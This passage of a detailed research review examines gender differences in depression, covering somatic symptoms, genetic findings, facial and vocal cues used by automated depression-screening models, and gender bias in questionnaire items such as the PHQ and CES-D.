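The psychologist Brett Silverstein argued that these symptoms explain most of the gender gap in depression. One of his tests used the Epidemiologic Catchment Area study, which interviewed people in five US communities between 1980 and 1984. He divided participants who had ever had major depression into two groups. Those with "somatic depression" had also had disturbed sleep, fatigue and disturbed appetite. In most communities, each of these symptoms had to have lasted at least two weeks. He called every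 other case "pure depression", a slightly misleading name because it included people with insomnia and exhaustion but a normal appetite.

| Share of all respondents | Women | Men | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somatic depression | 2.8% | 1.4% | 1.4 |
| Pure depression | 2.3% | 1.7% | 0.6 |
| Either | 5.1% | 3.1% | 2.0 |

Somatic depression accounts for 70% of the gender gap in depression. Silverstein had found the same pattern in the original National Comorbidity Survey, and counted five samples in all that showed it. Later, in *The gender difference in depressive prevalence is due to high prevalence*, Silverstein, Ajdacic-Gross and colleagues (2017) traced the gap to women who had somatic depression but no depressed relatives. An excess confined to these women would fit a social cause better than an inherited one, provided people know whether their relatives have been depressed.

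The definition of somatic depression has changed. *Evidence for Broadening Criteria for Atypical Depression* describes a version requiring three of five features: fatigue, insomnia, disordered eating, poor body image or a preference for thinness, and frequent severe headaches. Several of these are more common in women whether or not they are depressed. Adding them to the definition can therefore widen the gender gap in somatic depression, just as adding heavy drinking, which is more common in men, narrows the gap in depression overall.

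Delisle and colleagues made two objections to the original work. The first was that somatic depression was too rare to matter, because more than 90% of depressed people did not have it. They seem to have misread the 2.8% and 1.4% figures, which are shares of everyone in the survey. Among respondents with depression, about 55% of the women and 45% of the men had the somatic form.

Their other objection is stronger. Silverstein did not adjust for how many symptoms people had, and anyone with many symptoms is likely to have all three bodily ones (disturbed sleep, fatigue and disturbed appetite). Under the current diagnostic rules, 105 combinations of exactly five symptoms qualify as major depression, and only nine of them (9%) include all three. Of the nine combinations of eight symptoms, six do (67%). If depressed women had more symptoms of every kind, they would also have more "somatic depression".

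The difference in severity between depressed men and women depends on the sample and perhaps on who does the rating. Before matching, Delisle's women averaged 29.8 on the self-rated Beck inventory and the men 27.5. But in *Gender differences in MDD*, clinicians saw no difference in severity between men and women in a sample of 1,131 depressed Dutch outpatients.

Matching men and women on mood and thought deals with this problem directly. The matched women still scored 1.3 points higher than the men (95% interval 0.7 to 1.8), or 0.30 standard deviations, on the seven items that Delisle and colleagues classed as somatic. Two of those items, irritability and concentration, hardly differed between the sexes, which diluted the result. Delisle and colleagues also looked for a somatic type of depression and found it in 7% of women and 5% of men, a difference that could be due to chance. However,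 they required a score of at least 2 on all seven items, which is far stricter than Silverstein's requirement of three symptoms.

If bodily symptoms follow a bell curve among depressed people, Silverstein's 55% and 45% correspond to a gap of about 0.25 standard deviations, close to Delisle's 0.30. Both results are consistent with a modest average shift towards bodily symptoms in women, and neither requires a separate, mainly female illness to explain it.

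### Why women might report more

Women report more bodily symptoms than men even when they are not depressed. Kroenke and Spitzer's *Gender differences in the reporting of physical and somatoform symptoms* (1998) found that women reported 12 of 13 physical symptoms more often, typically with 1.5 to 2.5 times the odds. Ten of the differences were statistically significant. In a 2001 review, Barsky, Peekna and Borus gave several possible reasons, some better supported than others.

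One possible explanation for sex differences in bodily symptoms is that women perceive bodily sensations more keenly. *Female sex and femininity independently associate with common somatic symptom trajectories* cites biological differences in how the sexes process pain, which would support this. However, in an article for the World Economic Forum (2022), researchers describe their own meta-analysis, in which women were significantly less accurate than men at judging their heartbeat. The results for the lungs and stomach were less clear. Women may still notice more sensations, even if they judge them less accurately.

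Another explanation is that girls learn that they may admit to discomfort and boys learn to hide it. If so, people with more feminine roles and traits should report more symptoms, whatever their sex. Earlier studies, which questioned people once, found this. But *Female sex and femininity* followed symptoms over time and found that femininity was associated with milder symptoms that were less likely to increase, even though being female was associated with worse ones. This does not fit the socialisation explanation well, although an index of femininity may not measure willingness to complain.

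Anxiety and depression both produce bodily symptoms and are more common in women. In Kroenke and Spitzer's data, mental disorders were the strongest predictor of symptoms, but gender still predicted symptoms after they adjusted for these disorders. Anxiety may explain more of the gender difference in bodily symptoms among people with depression. In Silverstein's survey, 31.4% of women with somatic depression had also had an anxiety disorder, compared with 22.9% of women with pure depression. However, in *Somatic symptom load in men and women from middle to high age*, a study of 7,925 Germans, depression was less closely tied to bodily symptoms in women than in men. For a screening system, a bodily complaint would therefore be a weaker sign of depression in a woman than in a man.

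Sexual abuse may also help explain why women report more bodily symptoms than men, because more women experience it and it can leave lasting symptoms. *Lifetime abuse and somatic symptoms among older women and men in Europe* reports an average symptom score of 27.6 for women who had experienced sexual abuse and 18.8 for other women. The corresponding scores for men were 13.4 and 12.1, a difference that could be due to chance. But among people who had not been sexually abused, women still scored about 7 points higher than men, so this kind of abuse cannot explain most of the gap.

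Barsky, Peekna and Borus also considered bias in medical care. Armitage, Schneiderman and Bass (1979), in *Response of physicians to medical complaints in men and women*, audited the charts of 52 married couples and found that doctors investigated five common complaints, including fatigue, more extensively in the husbands. If doctors investigate women less thoroughly, they may leave more of women's physical illnesses untreated or mistake them for depression. The study is small and old, and it offers little evidence on why women answer questionnaires differently from men.

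### Genes and body weight

Biology may contribute more directly to the difference in appetite and weight. *Sex-stratified genome-wide association meta-analysis of major depressive disorder* (Thomas, Thorp and colleagues, 2025) compared common genetic variants in people with and without depression, separately for each sex. It included 130,471 depressed women, 64,805 depressed men and about 292,000 people without depression.

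Men and women share most of the genetic risk for depression. The genetic correlation between male and female depression, which would be 1 if the same variants had the same effects in both sexes, was 0.90. When Thomas and colleagues compared men and women from the same cohort, it was 1.02, which is within sampling error of 1, so the lower figure probably reflects differences between the cohorts. However, their models suggested that about 7,100 variants influence depression in both sexes and another 6,100 influence it only in women.

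Depression in women had significantly stronger genetic correlations with body mass index and metabolic syndrome than depression in men did. Metabolic syndrome is a combination of problems such as high blood pressure, high blood sugar and excess fat around the waist. Thomas and colleagues suggest that shared biological mechanisms may help explain why metabolic symptoms are more common in depressed women.

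They also estimated that depression and body mass index share about 8,500 variants in women and 4,700 in men. The number is higher in women largely because the estimated total of depression variants is also higher in women. The shared variants make up about two thirds of that total in each sex.

The study compared diagnoses, not symptoms, so it cannot show that these variants make depressed women eat more. A genetic correlation could also arise if being heavier leads to depression more often in women, through illness or stigma. The effective sample size was 1.65 times as large for women as for men, which could exaggerate differences. All participants had European ancestry.

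### What the bodily items do to a total score

Take two invented people who give identical answers about mood and thought:

| PHQ-8 item | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Little interest or pleasure | 1 | 1 |
| Feeling down or hopeless | 2 | 2 |
| Feeling like a failure | 1 | 1 |
| Trouble concentrating | 1 | 1 |
| Sleep | 2 | 1 |
| Tiredness | 2 | 1 |
| Appetite | 1 | 0 |
| Slowness or restlessness | 0 | 0 |
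| **Total** | **10** | **7** |

Suppose the data used to train a screening model label a woman as depressed but not another person who feels equally low. Her label is reasonable if depression is disturbing her sleep and appetite, but misleading if she sleeps badly because she has a newborn.

The average gap between men and women is much smaller than the three points in this example. Suppose half of women score one point higher than men with the same mood, which makes the average gap half a point, roughly what Delisle found in matched patients. Half of the women who would otherwise have scored 9 would then score 10 and be labelled depressed in the training data. A later section covers formal tests of item bias, which help determine whether those extra points reflect depression or something else.

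The PHQ-8 also hides some differences because it gives the same points for sleeping too little as for sleeping too much, for poor appetite as for overeating, and for slowness as for restlessness. A sluggish woman who oversleeps and an agitated man who can't sleep may get the same total, even though they would move quite differently on video.

Physical illness can affect these items far more than gender does. In *Base Rates of Depressive Symptoms in Patients with Coronary Heart Disease*, 74.9% of patients reported low energy and 69.4% reported sleep problems on at least several days in the past two weeks, but 38.0% reported feeling down. In *Sex differences in the rate and factors for elevated depressive symptoms* (2026), which covers people with multiple sclerosis, inflammatory bowel disease or rheumatoid arthritis, tiredness affected 77% of the women and 70% of the men, and sleep problems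 affected about 63% of both. Neither difference was statistically significant. Someone whose illness causes exhaustion, poor sleep and loss of appetite nearly every day scores 9 from those three symptoms alone, even with no low mood.

Pregnancy and caring for a newborn can disturb sleep, energy and appetite even in women who are not depressed. In *Does One Treatment Fit All?*, 98.7% of about 900 women with depression around the time of birth had somatic symptoms. The study had no comparison group of healthy mothers, so it cannot show how many of those symptoms came from depression. Three quarters of the women had lost their appetite and only 2.2% were overeating, whereas increased appetite stood out among the depressed sisters.

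## Signs of depression in the face, voice and movement of men and women

Slowness or restlessness is the only PHQ-8 item that other people can see. Software that analyzes recordings measures many more outward signs, from the strength of a smile to the sound of a vowel. Depression might change these signs in men but not in women, or change them in opposite directions in the two groups. A model that learned one pattern for everybody would then misjudge one of the groups, even if its training labels were perfect.

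### What the software measures

In each frame of a video, a face tracker marks several dozen points on the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth. Software uses these points to estimate **facial action units**, the numbered muscle movements in a catalogue called the Facial Action Coding System. Unit 12 pulls the corners of the lips up, as in a smile, unit 15 pulls them down, and unit 14 tightens them into a dimple. The software also estimates **head pose** (the angles of nodding, turning and tilting) and **gaze** (the direction of the eyes).

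In *Automatic Behavior Descriptors for Psychological Disorder Analysis*, Scherer, Stratou and colleagues rated smiling from 0 to 100 in every video frame and averaged the ratings over the interview. A low average can mean that someone smiles rarely, weakly or briefly, so they also measured how long strong smiles lasted.

Vocal **pitch** is the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate, and **loudness** is the volume a listener perceives. **Spectral features** describe how the voice's energy is distributed between low and high frequencies. The most common are the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). To calculate them, software cuts speech into very short slices and measures each slice's energy in frequency bands spaced to roughly match human hearing. It then takes the logarithm of each band's energy and describes the resulting curve as a sum of waves, where each coefficient is the weight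 of one wave. Low-numbered coefficients describe the curve's broad shape, and higher ones describe its finer detail. MFCCs depend on the shape of the throat and mouth, but they don't correspond to anything a listener could easily name.

### What changes with depression

Girard and colleagues (2014), in *Nonverbal Social Withdrawal in Depression*, filmed depressed patients in several interviews over the course of treatment. When their symptoms were severe, patients showed less of facial action units 12 and 15 and more of unit 14. They also moved their heads less and more slowly. Because the study compared each patient's behavior at different times, lasting differences between people, including those between men and women, cannot explain the result.

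The drop in unit 15 is odd if depression simply makes people look sad. *Digital Phenotyping for Differential Diagnosis of Major Depressive Episode*, a review, explains it as social withdrawal, in which depressed people make fewer expressions that invite others closer and more that keep them away, such as contempt. That explanation depends on reading unit 14 as contempt, which is open to question because *Markers of positive affect and brain state synchrony discriminate melancholic from non-melancholic* counts the same movement as part of smiling. In that study, people with melancholic depression, a form marked by an inability to feel pleasure, showed less of both units 12 and 14 than other depressed people while watching a stand-up comedian.

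Reduced smiling is one of the more consistent findings, but the effect is modest. In the face-to-face interviews that Scherer and colleagues analysed, smile intensity averaged 12.8 among people who scored as depressed and 19.9 among the others, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. The p-value was 0.04 on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction, and would be about 0.08 on the usual two-tailed test. Smile length and gaze direction did not differ reliably between the two groups. The gap in smile intensity was slightly larger for anxiety (0.56) and PTSD (0.55), so a weak smile is better seen as a sign of distress than of depression specifically.

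Evidence on other facial movements is less consistent. *Language, Speech, and Facial Expression Features for Artificial Intelligence–Based Detection*, a review of reviews, links depression to more frowning and less eyebrow movement overall. According to *Non-verbal behaviours as predictors for treatment response*, patients generally move more and become more expressive over time, but one study found that expressivity fell as symptoms improved. *Prediction of Depression Symptoms with Face and Eye Movement Tracking* suggests that the direction of such changes could depend on the experiment and the participants.

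Depressed people's speech tends to be quieter, lower and slower, with longer pauses, according to earlier work summarised in *A gender-emotion interaction multi-task network for depression recognition via transformer-based multimodal fusion*. Spectral features often change too. *Acoustic-based machine learning approaches for depression detection in Chinese university students* compared 103 students in a depression group with 103 controls and found differences in 32 acoustic features, 25 of them spectral. The depression group averaged only 8.2 on the PHQ-9, so many of its members had fairly mild symptoms.

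### Two kinds of gender difference

Men and women can differ on a feature that is unrelated to depression. In their study of vowel space (how distinctly people pronounce vowels), Scherer and colleagues also measured how widely the second resonance of the vocal tract ranged during speech. The range averaged 401 Hz for women and 373 Hz for men, a difference of 0.68 standard deviations. It was nearly the same for depressed participants (376 Hz) as for the others (381 Hz).

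Statisticians call an average difference between men and women a main effect of gender. An interaction means that depression changes the feature by different amounts, or in different directions, in men and women. Only an interaction is a gender difference in how depression shows itself:

interaction = (depressed men − healthy men) − (depressed women − healthy women)

These invented averages show the difference:

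| Feature | Healthy men | Depressed men | Healthy women | Depressed women | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch (Hz) | 120 | 112 | 205 | 197 | −8 − (−8) = 0 |
| Frowns per minute | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 − (−1) = 2 |

Pitch differs enough between men and women for a model to infer gender from it, as a later section explains, but depression lowers it by 8 Hz in both. Depressed men frown more than healthy men, while depressed women frown less than healthy women. If a sample has equal numbers of depressed men, healthy men, depressed women and healthy women, the depressed and healthy groups both average 2.5 frowns per minute, so an analysis that ignores gender would find no difference in frowning. A system that flagged everyone above 2.5 would flag the typical depressed man and the typical healthy woman.

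Many studies account for gender in ways that cannot show whether the effects of depression differ between men and women. The Chinese student study had 75 women and 28 men in each group, so a difference in gender mix could not be mistaken for an effect of depression. *Dynamics of following and leading* found that more severely depressed patients less often initiated movements that their clinicians then matched, even after adjustment for gender.

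Interactions are also hard to detect, because the estimate depends on four group averages, each with its own sampling error. If scores have the same spread in every group, an interaction becomes statistically significant at about

1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d) standard deviations,

where a, b, c and d are the numbers of people in the four groups. The smallest group matters most, and in this research it usually consists of depressed women.

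### Frowning and gender-dependent classifiers

Stratou, Scherer and colleagues (2013), in *Automatic Nonverbal Behavior Indicators of Depression and PTSD*, reported that classifiers that took gender into account were significantly better at recognising psychological conditions than classifiers that ignored it. They analysed emotional expression, how much expressions varied and how much people moved in 53 video-recorded interviews with a virtual human.

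Frowning is the best-known example of a cue that changes in opposite directions in depressed men and women. The example comes from press coverage of MultiSense, tracking software that the same group used. According to GOOD's *technology detects facial expressions better than humans*, depressed men frowned more than other men, whereas depressed women frowned less than other women. Richard (2015) gives the same result in *Betrayed by your face?*. Depressed people smiled as often as others, but their smiles were shorter.

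A reversal like this is an interaction between gender and depression. It would explain why classifiers improve when they treat men and women separately, but a main effect of gender could also explain it. Suppose healthy women smile more than healthy men, and depression reduces smiling equally in both. A single cut-off would then miss some depressed women and flag some healthy men, and separate cut-offs would fix this. The improvement therefore shows that gender is useful information for a classifier, but depression may still have the same effects in men and women.

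The sample of 53 interviews is also small for testing an interaction between gender and depression. *Audiovisual Behavior Descriptors for Depression Assessment* (Scherer, Stratou and Morency, 2013), a closely related study, analysed 39 interviews. About 36% of the participants were depressed, and about 37% of the people recruited were women. If the 53 interviews had the same mix, they included about seven depressed women, and an interaction would have had to reach about 1.2 standard deviations to be significant. Even if a cue rose by 0.45 standard deviations in depressed men and fell by 0.45 in depressed women, the interaction would be only 0.9. Interactions that do reach significance in so small a sample are probably overestimated.

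Classifier results from such samples are also unstable. With the same voice features from the same 39 people, one algorithm was right 51% of the time and another 77%. The classifier that used only video was right 64% of the time, the same as if it had called everyone healthy. Combining voice and video raised accuracy to 90%. Because accuracy varies this much, the gain from gender-dependent classifiers needs confirmation in a larger sample before designers rely on it.

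### A voice feature that differed only in men

In *Acoustic differences between healthy and depressed people*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) recorded 47 patients with major depression from a psychiatric hospital in Beijing and 57 healthy people of similar age and gender mix. The patients had taken no psychiatric drugs for at least two weeks. Everyone talked about video clips, answered questions, read aloud and described pictures. Each task had a happy, a neutral and a sad version, which made 12 recordings per person. Wang and colleagues compared 25 acoustic features in each.

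Loudness, MFCC5 and MFCC7 were much lower in the depressed group in all 12 situations. When people answered happy questions, for instance, average loudness on the software's scale was 0.38 in the healthy group and 0.17 in the depressed group, a gap of more than one standard deviation.

The pitch figures need more caution. In the same task, pitch averaged 128 Hz in the healthy group and 91 Hz in the depressed group. Most of the depressed speakers were women, and 91 Hz is low even for a man. The software probably counted moments without vocal-fold vibration as 0 Hz, in which case longer pauses would lower the average even if the pitch of the speech did not change.

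When Wang and colleagues analysed men and women separately, MFCC3 differed between depressed and healthy people only in men. They say this fits earlier research in which MFCCs helped to identify a speaker's gender. But that research concerns the overall difference between men's and women's MFCCs, which can exist even if depression changes MFCCs in the same way in both.

A significant result in men but not in women does not establish an interaction. The study had 21 depressed and 30 healthy men, and 26 depressed and 27 healthy women. Because it made many comparisons, it used a significance threshold of 0.001. If the separate analyses for men and women used the same threshold, a feature had to differ by about one standard deviation between depressed and healthy people to be significant. A difference of 1.1 standard deviations in men and 0.9 in women would then have counted as "only in men",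 although the interaction was only 0.2. With these group sizes, an interaction would need to be about 0.78 standard deviations to be significant even at the usual 0.05 threshold.

MFCC3 is therefore a good candidate for a proper test, which would compare the two differences directly. The review *Speech analysis and speech emotion recognition in mental disease* describes another candidate result from a study of 61 older Koreans, which found a gender difference in the acoustic features related to depression. That sample is also small to divide by gender.

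### Vowel space in 253 people

The study of vowel space by Scherer and colleagues appears to suggest otherwise, describing the measure as robust to demographic differences. Vowel space did not differ reliably by race, ethnicity or education. It averaged 0.55 in men and 0.51 in women, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

These are all main effects, and the study did not test whether depression reduces vowel space equally in men and women. Although the total sample was large, it included only 33 depressed men and 14 depressed women. An interaction between depression and gender would have had to reach 0.70 standard deviations to be significant, which is larger than the overall effect of depression on vowel space (0.43). Even if depression had affected only men's vowels, a test in this sample would probably have missed the difference.

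The effect of depression on vowel space is uncertain. It shrank to 0.20 standard deviations and was no longer significant (p = 0.11) after Scherer and colleagues accounted for PTSD, gender and education. In a set of German recordings of people reading aloud, depressed speakers also had a smaller vowel space, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.27). Suicidal adolescents had a smaller vowel space than other adolescents, so the measure may reflect distress more broadly.

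Women's average vowel space of 0.51 is closer to the average for depressed people (0.49) than to that for everyone else (0.55). If the difference between men and women is real, a single cut-off would flag more healthy women than healthy men, even without an interaction between gender and depression. The gender-specific reference triangle would not prevent this.

### The same test in China and the United States

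Cameron, Cheong and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Gender Fairness in Depression Prediction*, tested for interactions directly. They used the Chinese Multimodal Depression Corpus (CMDC), which has 78 participants, and the 275 US interviews in E-DAIC. For both, they used features from the same two programs, one for video and one for sound. Their statistical method, multivariate analysis of variance, tests a whole set of related features at once. For the Chinese data, they ran it separately for each interview question:

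| Set of features | China: changed with depression | China: changed differently in men and women | US: changed with depression | US: changed differently in men and women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial action units | 3 of 7 questions | 0 of 7 | No | No |
| Gaze | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | Yes | No |
| Head pose | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 | No | No |
| Pitch and related features | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | No | No |
| Loudness and related features | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | No | No |
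| Spectral features | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | No | No |

The bottom row has the best direct evidence of a gender difference in how depression affects the voice. Depression was associated with a different spectral change in Chinese men than in Chinese women on all ten questions they answered. But the same people answered every question, so this is one finding in one sample. Five of the ten p-values were between 0.01 and 0.04, too high to remain significant after a standard correction for ten tests. The method also does not identify which spectral feature is responsible or whether the change was larger in men or women.

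The failure to find interactions between gender and depression in the visual features is weak evidence that none exist. Judging by the published statistics, the Chinese video analysis covered only 45 people, and its test for facial action units included 18 features. The US sample is much larger, but depression had no detectable effect on the voice there. Opposite effects in men and women could have cancelled each other out, but the interaction tests showed no sign of that.

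Cameron and colleagues consider it "not conclusive" whether culture explains the contrast between the countries. The Chinese participants answered a fixed set of clinically approved questions, while the US participants had a looser conversation with a virtual interviewer. Asking everyone the same questions makes people easier to compare, which could reveal effects that a casual conversation hides. Depression may also be more visible in China. The recordings differed too much for Cameron and colleagues to compare the datasets statistically.

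They then trained seven standard algorithms to classify people as depressed or not, using voice, transcripts and video alone and in every combination. They divided each dataset into five parts with the same mix of gender and depression, trained on four parts, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. These are the results for a small neural network, which they chose as the best model overall:

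| Input | China: accuracy | China: ratio, women to men | US: accuracy | US: ratio, women to men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 93% | 0.69 | 69% | 1.00 |
| Transcript | 79% | 1.10 | 70% | 1.08 |
| Video | 98% | 1.00 | 61% | 1.14 |
| All three | 96% | 0.92 | 68% | 1.03 |

All seven algorithms that used Chinese voices gave positive results to a smaller share of women than of men. The ratio of the women's share to the men's ranged from 0.44 to 0.75. The interaction between depression and gender appeared in the voice data from this same dataset, and a model that learned mainly the male pattern could produce such a result.

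However, the ratio does not show that the models missed depressed women, because a low ratio would be correct if a smaller share of the women were depressed. Comparing sensitivity for men and women would show whether the models missed more depressed women, but Cameron and colleagues leave that to future work. They did report the gap in overall error between men and women, which was 7 percentage points for the neural network on Chinese voices, but not which group had more errors. That model was 93% accurate, so it made only five or six mistakes among all 78 people.

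The US ratios seem to treat "not depressed" as the positive result. With 69% accuracy and the reported F1 score of 0.80, correct positive results must make up about 62% of the sample, and far fewer people than that are depressed in the DAIC interviews. The ratio of 1.14 for video would then mean that the model classified women as healthy slightly more often than men. These models were not good detectors in any case. If E-DAIC has the same share of depressed people as the training portion of DAIC-WOZ, calling everyone healthy would be right 72% of the time, which is better than 69% accuracy.

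### Are depressed women more expressive?

One version of this claim is that women show more emotion than men whether or not they are depressed. This would be a main effect of gender, but it could still cause errors, because a model that treats a lively face as a sign of health would miss depressed women more often than depressed men.

None of these studies supports the other version, that depression dampens women's expressions less than men's. In the press reports, depressed women frowned less than other women and depressed men frowned more than other men, so only the women showed reduced expression on this cue. Cameron and colleagues found no interaction for facial movement, gaze or head pose in either country, and the direction of their result for spectral features is unknown. Frequent weeping helped to distinguish depressed girls from depressed boys in the Rome hospital study, but it is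 a clinical symptom and may be a poor guide to someone's face during a 20-minute interview.

The studies are too small to rule out the claim. If depression reduced smiling by 0.45 standard deviations in men and not at all in women, a study would need about 620 people, split equally among depressed and non-depressed men and women, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference between the sexes. If the difference were 0.2, it would need about 3,100. *A systematic review on automated clinical depression diagnosis* covers 264 studies, of which 25 used facial landmarks, with a median dataset of 49 people.

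Researchers would also have to choose their cues in advance. A team that tests 20 unrelated cues at the usual threshold of 0.05 can expect one significant interaction by chance, and someone can probably think of a reason why depressed men and women should differ on that cue. For now, developers have better grounds for correcting for ordinary differences between men's and women's faces and voices than for training a model to expect male and female forms of depression.

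## How questionnaires and self-report shape the labels

Most screening models learn to reproduce a questionnaire result, and that result depends on what each participant noticed, admitted and had the chance to report. Take an invented man who has slept badly, felt hopeless and avoided his friends for a month. He could lose the label "depressed" at any of these steps:

| Step | How he could lose the label |
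|---|---|
| Noticing the symptom | He puts his exhaustion down to work |
| Admitting it | He knows he feels hopeless but ticks "not at all" |
| Finding a question about it | He has started drinking and shouting, and the form has no item on either |
| Adding up the points | He has few of the bodily symptoms that can supply half the total |
| Comparing the total with the cut-off | He scores 9 |

A depressed woman could also miss the label for the same reasons. The question is whether this happens more often to men, and whether more women than men receive the label without being depressed.

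### Noticing and admitting symptoms

Evidence on whether people notice their own depression is mostly indirect. Healio's *Identifying depression, suggesting help may depend on gender* (2012) describes a survey in which the psychologist Viren Swami gave 1,218 British adults a short description of a person with symptoms. Whether they recognised depression depended on their own gender and on the gender of the person described. Swami thought men were probably under-reporting their own symptoms as a result, but recognising depression in a stranger is a different task from recognising it in oneself.

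Differences in memory could also affect the labels. In *A Hypothesis of Gender Differences in Self-Reporting Symptom of Depression*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2021) cite research in which men were more likely than women to forget milder episodes. Such forgetting would distort interviews about lifetime depression more than the PHQ-8, which covers only the past two weeks.

Researchers have tested how willing people are to admit symptoms by asking the same questions under different conditions. In one experiment, men reported fewer depressive symptoms when the consent form indicated that a more involved follow-up might occur, while women did not. In another, from 1993, students answered the Beck Depression Inventory, presented either as part of a "Depression Research Project" or as a survey of the "hassles of everyday life". Men generally endorsed more items when they thought the survey was about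 hassles, and women did not.

Other experiments give less support to the idea that underreporting is a male habit. When researchers disguised the purpose of the Beck inventory for some of 238 members of the public, both men and women reported more of the core symptoms, although the researchers had expected the disguise to matter especially for men. A 1995 thesis from the University of Windsor in Canada compared four sets of instructions and found no significant effect on depression scores.

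Renaud and Page (2008), in *Reporting Differences in Depression and Health Risk Evaluations in Dissimilar Testing Conditions*, tried a more theatrical version with 143 Windsor students. Some of them sat in a quiet room where a tester in a white coat handed out forms headed "Illness Evaluation". The others filled in the same questions in a noisy cafeteria, with the headings removed. These were the average Beck scores:

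| | White coat | Cafeteria | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 9.8 | 13.4 | 3.6 |
| Women | 8.5 | 10.5 | 1.9 |

The differences followed the predicted pattern, but none was statistically significant. The men's result is nearly useless on its own, because only eight men with usable Beck scores were in the white-coat group. The 95% interval for the men's difference, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from about −7 to +15 points. Random assignment would rarely put so few of the 34 men in one group, so the allocation may have gone wrong.

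In a series of experiments reported in *Sex Differences in Depression*, Bryson and Pilon (1984) gave the Beck inventory in several ways and found no evidence that women were more depressed than men. The examiner's sex did not affect the answers.

It is fairly plausible that people hold back when a form is obviously about depression, but whether men hold back more than women is uncertain. The two experiments that support this difference found an effect in men and none in women. As with the voice feature in the Beijing study, that does not show that the effects differ between men and women.

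If men do hold back more, this could affect the DAIC labels, since some recruitment advertisements mentioned depression. But participants filled in the forms alone, which may have made it easier to be honest. They all did so under much the same conditions, so the dataset can't show how their answers would have changed under different ones.

### Whether an item works the same way for men and women

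Even honest answers can mislead if an item works differently for men and women. Psychologists usually study this with a simple model:

answer to an item = starting level + slope × depression + chance

Each questionnaire item has a starting level, which is the expected answer at a reference level of depression, and a slope, which is how quickly the answer rises as depression gets worse. A questionnaire has **measurement invariance** across gender if its items have the same starting levels and slopes for men and women. If an item's starting level or slope differs, equally depressed men and women will tend to answer it differently, which is called **differential item functioning**, or item bias.

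To test invariance, researchers fit the model to men and women at once and add restrictions in stages. They first require only that the same items belong together in both groups, then that the slopes also match, and then that the starting levels match too. If a restriction is false, the model should fit noticeably worse. As a common rule of thumb, researchers accept a restriction if a fit index with a maximum of 1 falls by no more than 0.01.

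Crying is the clearest case of item bias. In *The Center for Epidemiologic Studies Depression Scale*, Carleton, Thibodeau and colleagues (2013) combined answers to the CES-D, a 20-item questionnaire about the past week, from 4,622 students, patients and members of the public. They plotted how men and women with the same total score answered each item. Only answers to "I had crying spells" differed markedly between the sexes. At low levels of depression, both mostly chose 0. At the highest levels, men were still most likely to choose 1, while women were most likely to choose 2 or 3.

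The bias grows with severity, so subtracting a point from every woman's total would not correct it. Mildly depressed women would then score too low, and severely depressed women would still score too high. Carleton and colleagues recommend dropping the item. They judged the curves by eye, so they may have missed smaller biases in other items.

Crying items can distort gender comparisons on other questionnaires too, but their effect on the total score varies. In *Dimensionality and scale properties of the Edinburgh Depression Scale (EDS)*, a study of people with type 2 diabetes, women scored up to 0.46 points higher on the crying item than equally depressed men. Small biases in other items ran the other way, and the expected totals hardly differed. *Can Gender and Age Impact on Response Pattern of Depressive Symptoms*, a study of college students, identified crying and loss of interest in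 sex as the Beck inventory items that might distort comparisons by gender or age.

*Revisiting the Geriatric Depression Scale* reports that women more readily endorsed four of the ten items in a short version of the scale, with a large bias for "feel like crying". Because all four biases ran in the same direction, they could not cancel each other out. The paper still calls the scale's performance equivalent across the sexes, because the area under the ROC curve was similar (0.856 for men and 0.817 for women).

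Similar areas under the ROC curve for men and women do not show that a single cut-off works the same way for both. Each area depends only on how people's scores rank within their own sex. If every woman's score rose by one point, the women's area would stay the same, but more women without depression would cross a fixed cut-off.

Adjusting for such items can also overcorrect. In *Gender Differences in Depression in the General Population of Indonesia*, women scored higher than men only on crying, being unable to "get going" and feeling that people were unfriendly. After adjustment for these three answers, men appeared significantly more depressed than women. But if men cry less easily than women, a man who cries as often as a woman is probably more depressed than she is. Comparing men and women with equal crying scores would then make men look more depressed even if the two sexes were equally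 depressed overall.

### The PHQ items

The PHQ-8 and PHQ-9 have no crying item, so the best-established bias doesn't affect labels based on them. Most tests of the items they do have suggest that they measure depression the same way in men and women. *Valid group comparisons can be made with the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9)* found this invariance by sex in Peru and cites similar results from 857 American students and 836 Spanish primary care patients. *Factor structure of the patient health questionnaire-9 and measurement invariance across gender* tested a seven-item version on Chinese university students. The fit index went from 0.974 to 0.973 when the researchers set the slopes equal for men and women, and did not change when they set the intercepts equal too.

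The exception is a Dutch study of primary care patients at high risk of depression, which the Peruvian paper also describes. The slope was steeper in women for sleep disturbance and in men for loss of interest. A difference in slope matters most at the severe end, where people are usually already above the cut-off, so it may change few labels.

These results seem to conflict with the finding by Delisle and colleagues that women had more bodily symptoms than men with matched mood and thought scores. One reason they can both be right is that a shift of a quarter of a point on one or two items may barely change the fit of a whole model. Another is how some researchers set up the test. *Bidimensional structure and measurement equivalence of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9*, which analysed three German cohorts, treated mood and thought as one dimension and bodily symptoms as another. In such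 a model, if women have worse sleep and less energy than men with the same mood, the difference appears as a higher average on the bodily dimension rather than as bias in any item.

A PHQ label, however, comes from a single total that combines the two dimensions. The German result supports comparing men and women on each dimension, but it does not show that a man and a woman who both score 10 have equally low moods.

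### What a test of invariance cannot detect

A test of invariance uses only people's answers to the questions on the form, so it can miss two of the problems that matter most for depressed men.

One is uniform under-reporting. Suppose men answer every item as if their depression were lower than it is by an amount d. The model for men becomes:

answer = starting level + slope × (depression − d) + chance

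The same equation describes men who really are less depressed by d. Because the slopes and starting levels match, the questionnaire passes the tests, and the analysis treats the whole difference as a difference in depression. The tests can detect underreporting limited to one symptom, such as crying, but not when a man underreports every symptom to the same degree.

A questionnaire can also leave out a symptom. If some depressed men mostly drink and lose their temper, and report little sadness, fatigue or guilt, their answers to the PHQ would be consistently low, like those of healthy men, and would fit the model. No test on these nine items could show that a tenth item, on anger, would have separated the two groups. Researchers need information from outside the questionnaire, and they also have to decide whether such behaviour belongs to depression, which remains disputed.

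### The PHQ against diagnostic interviews

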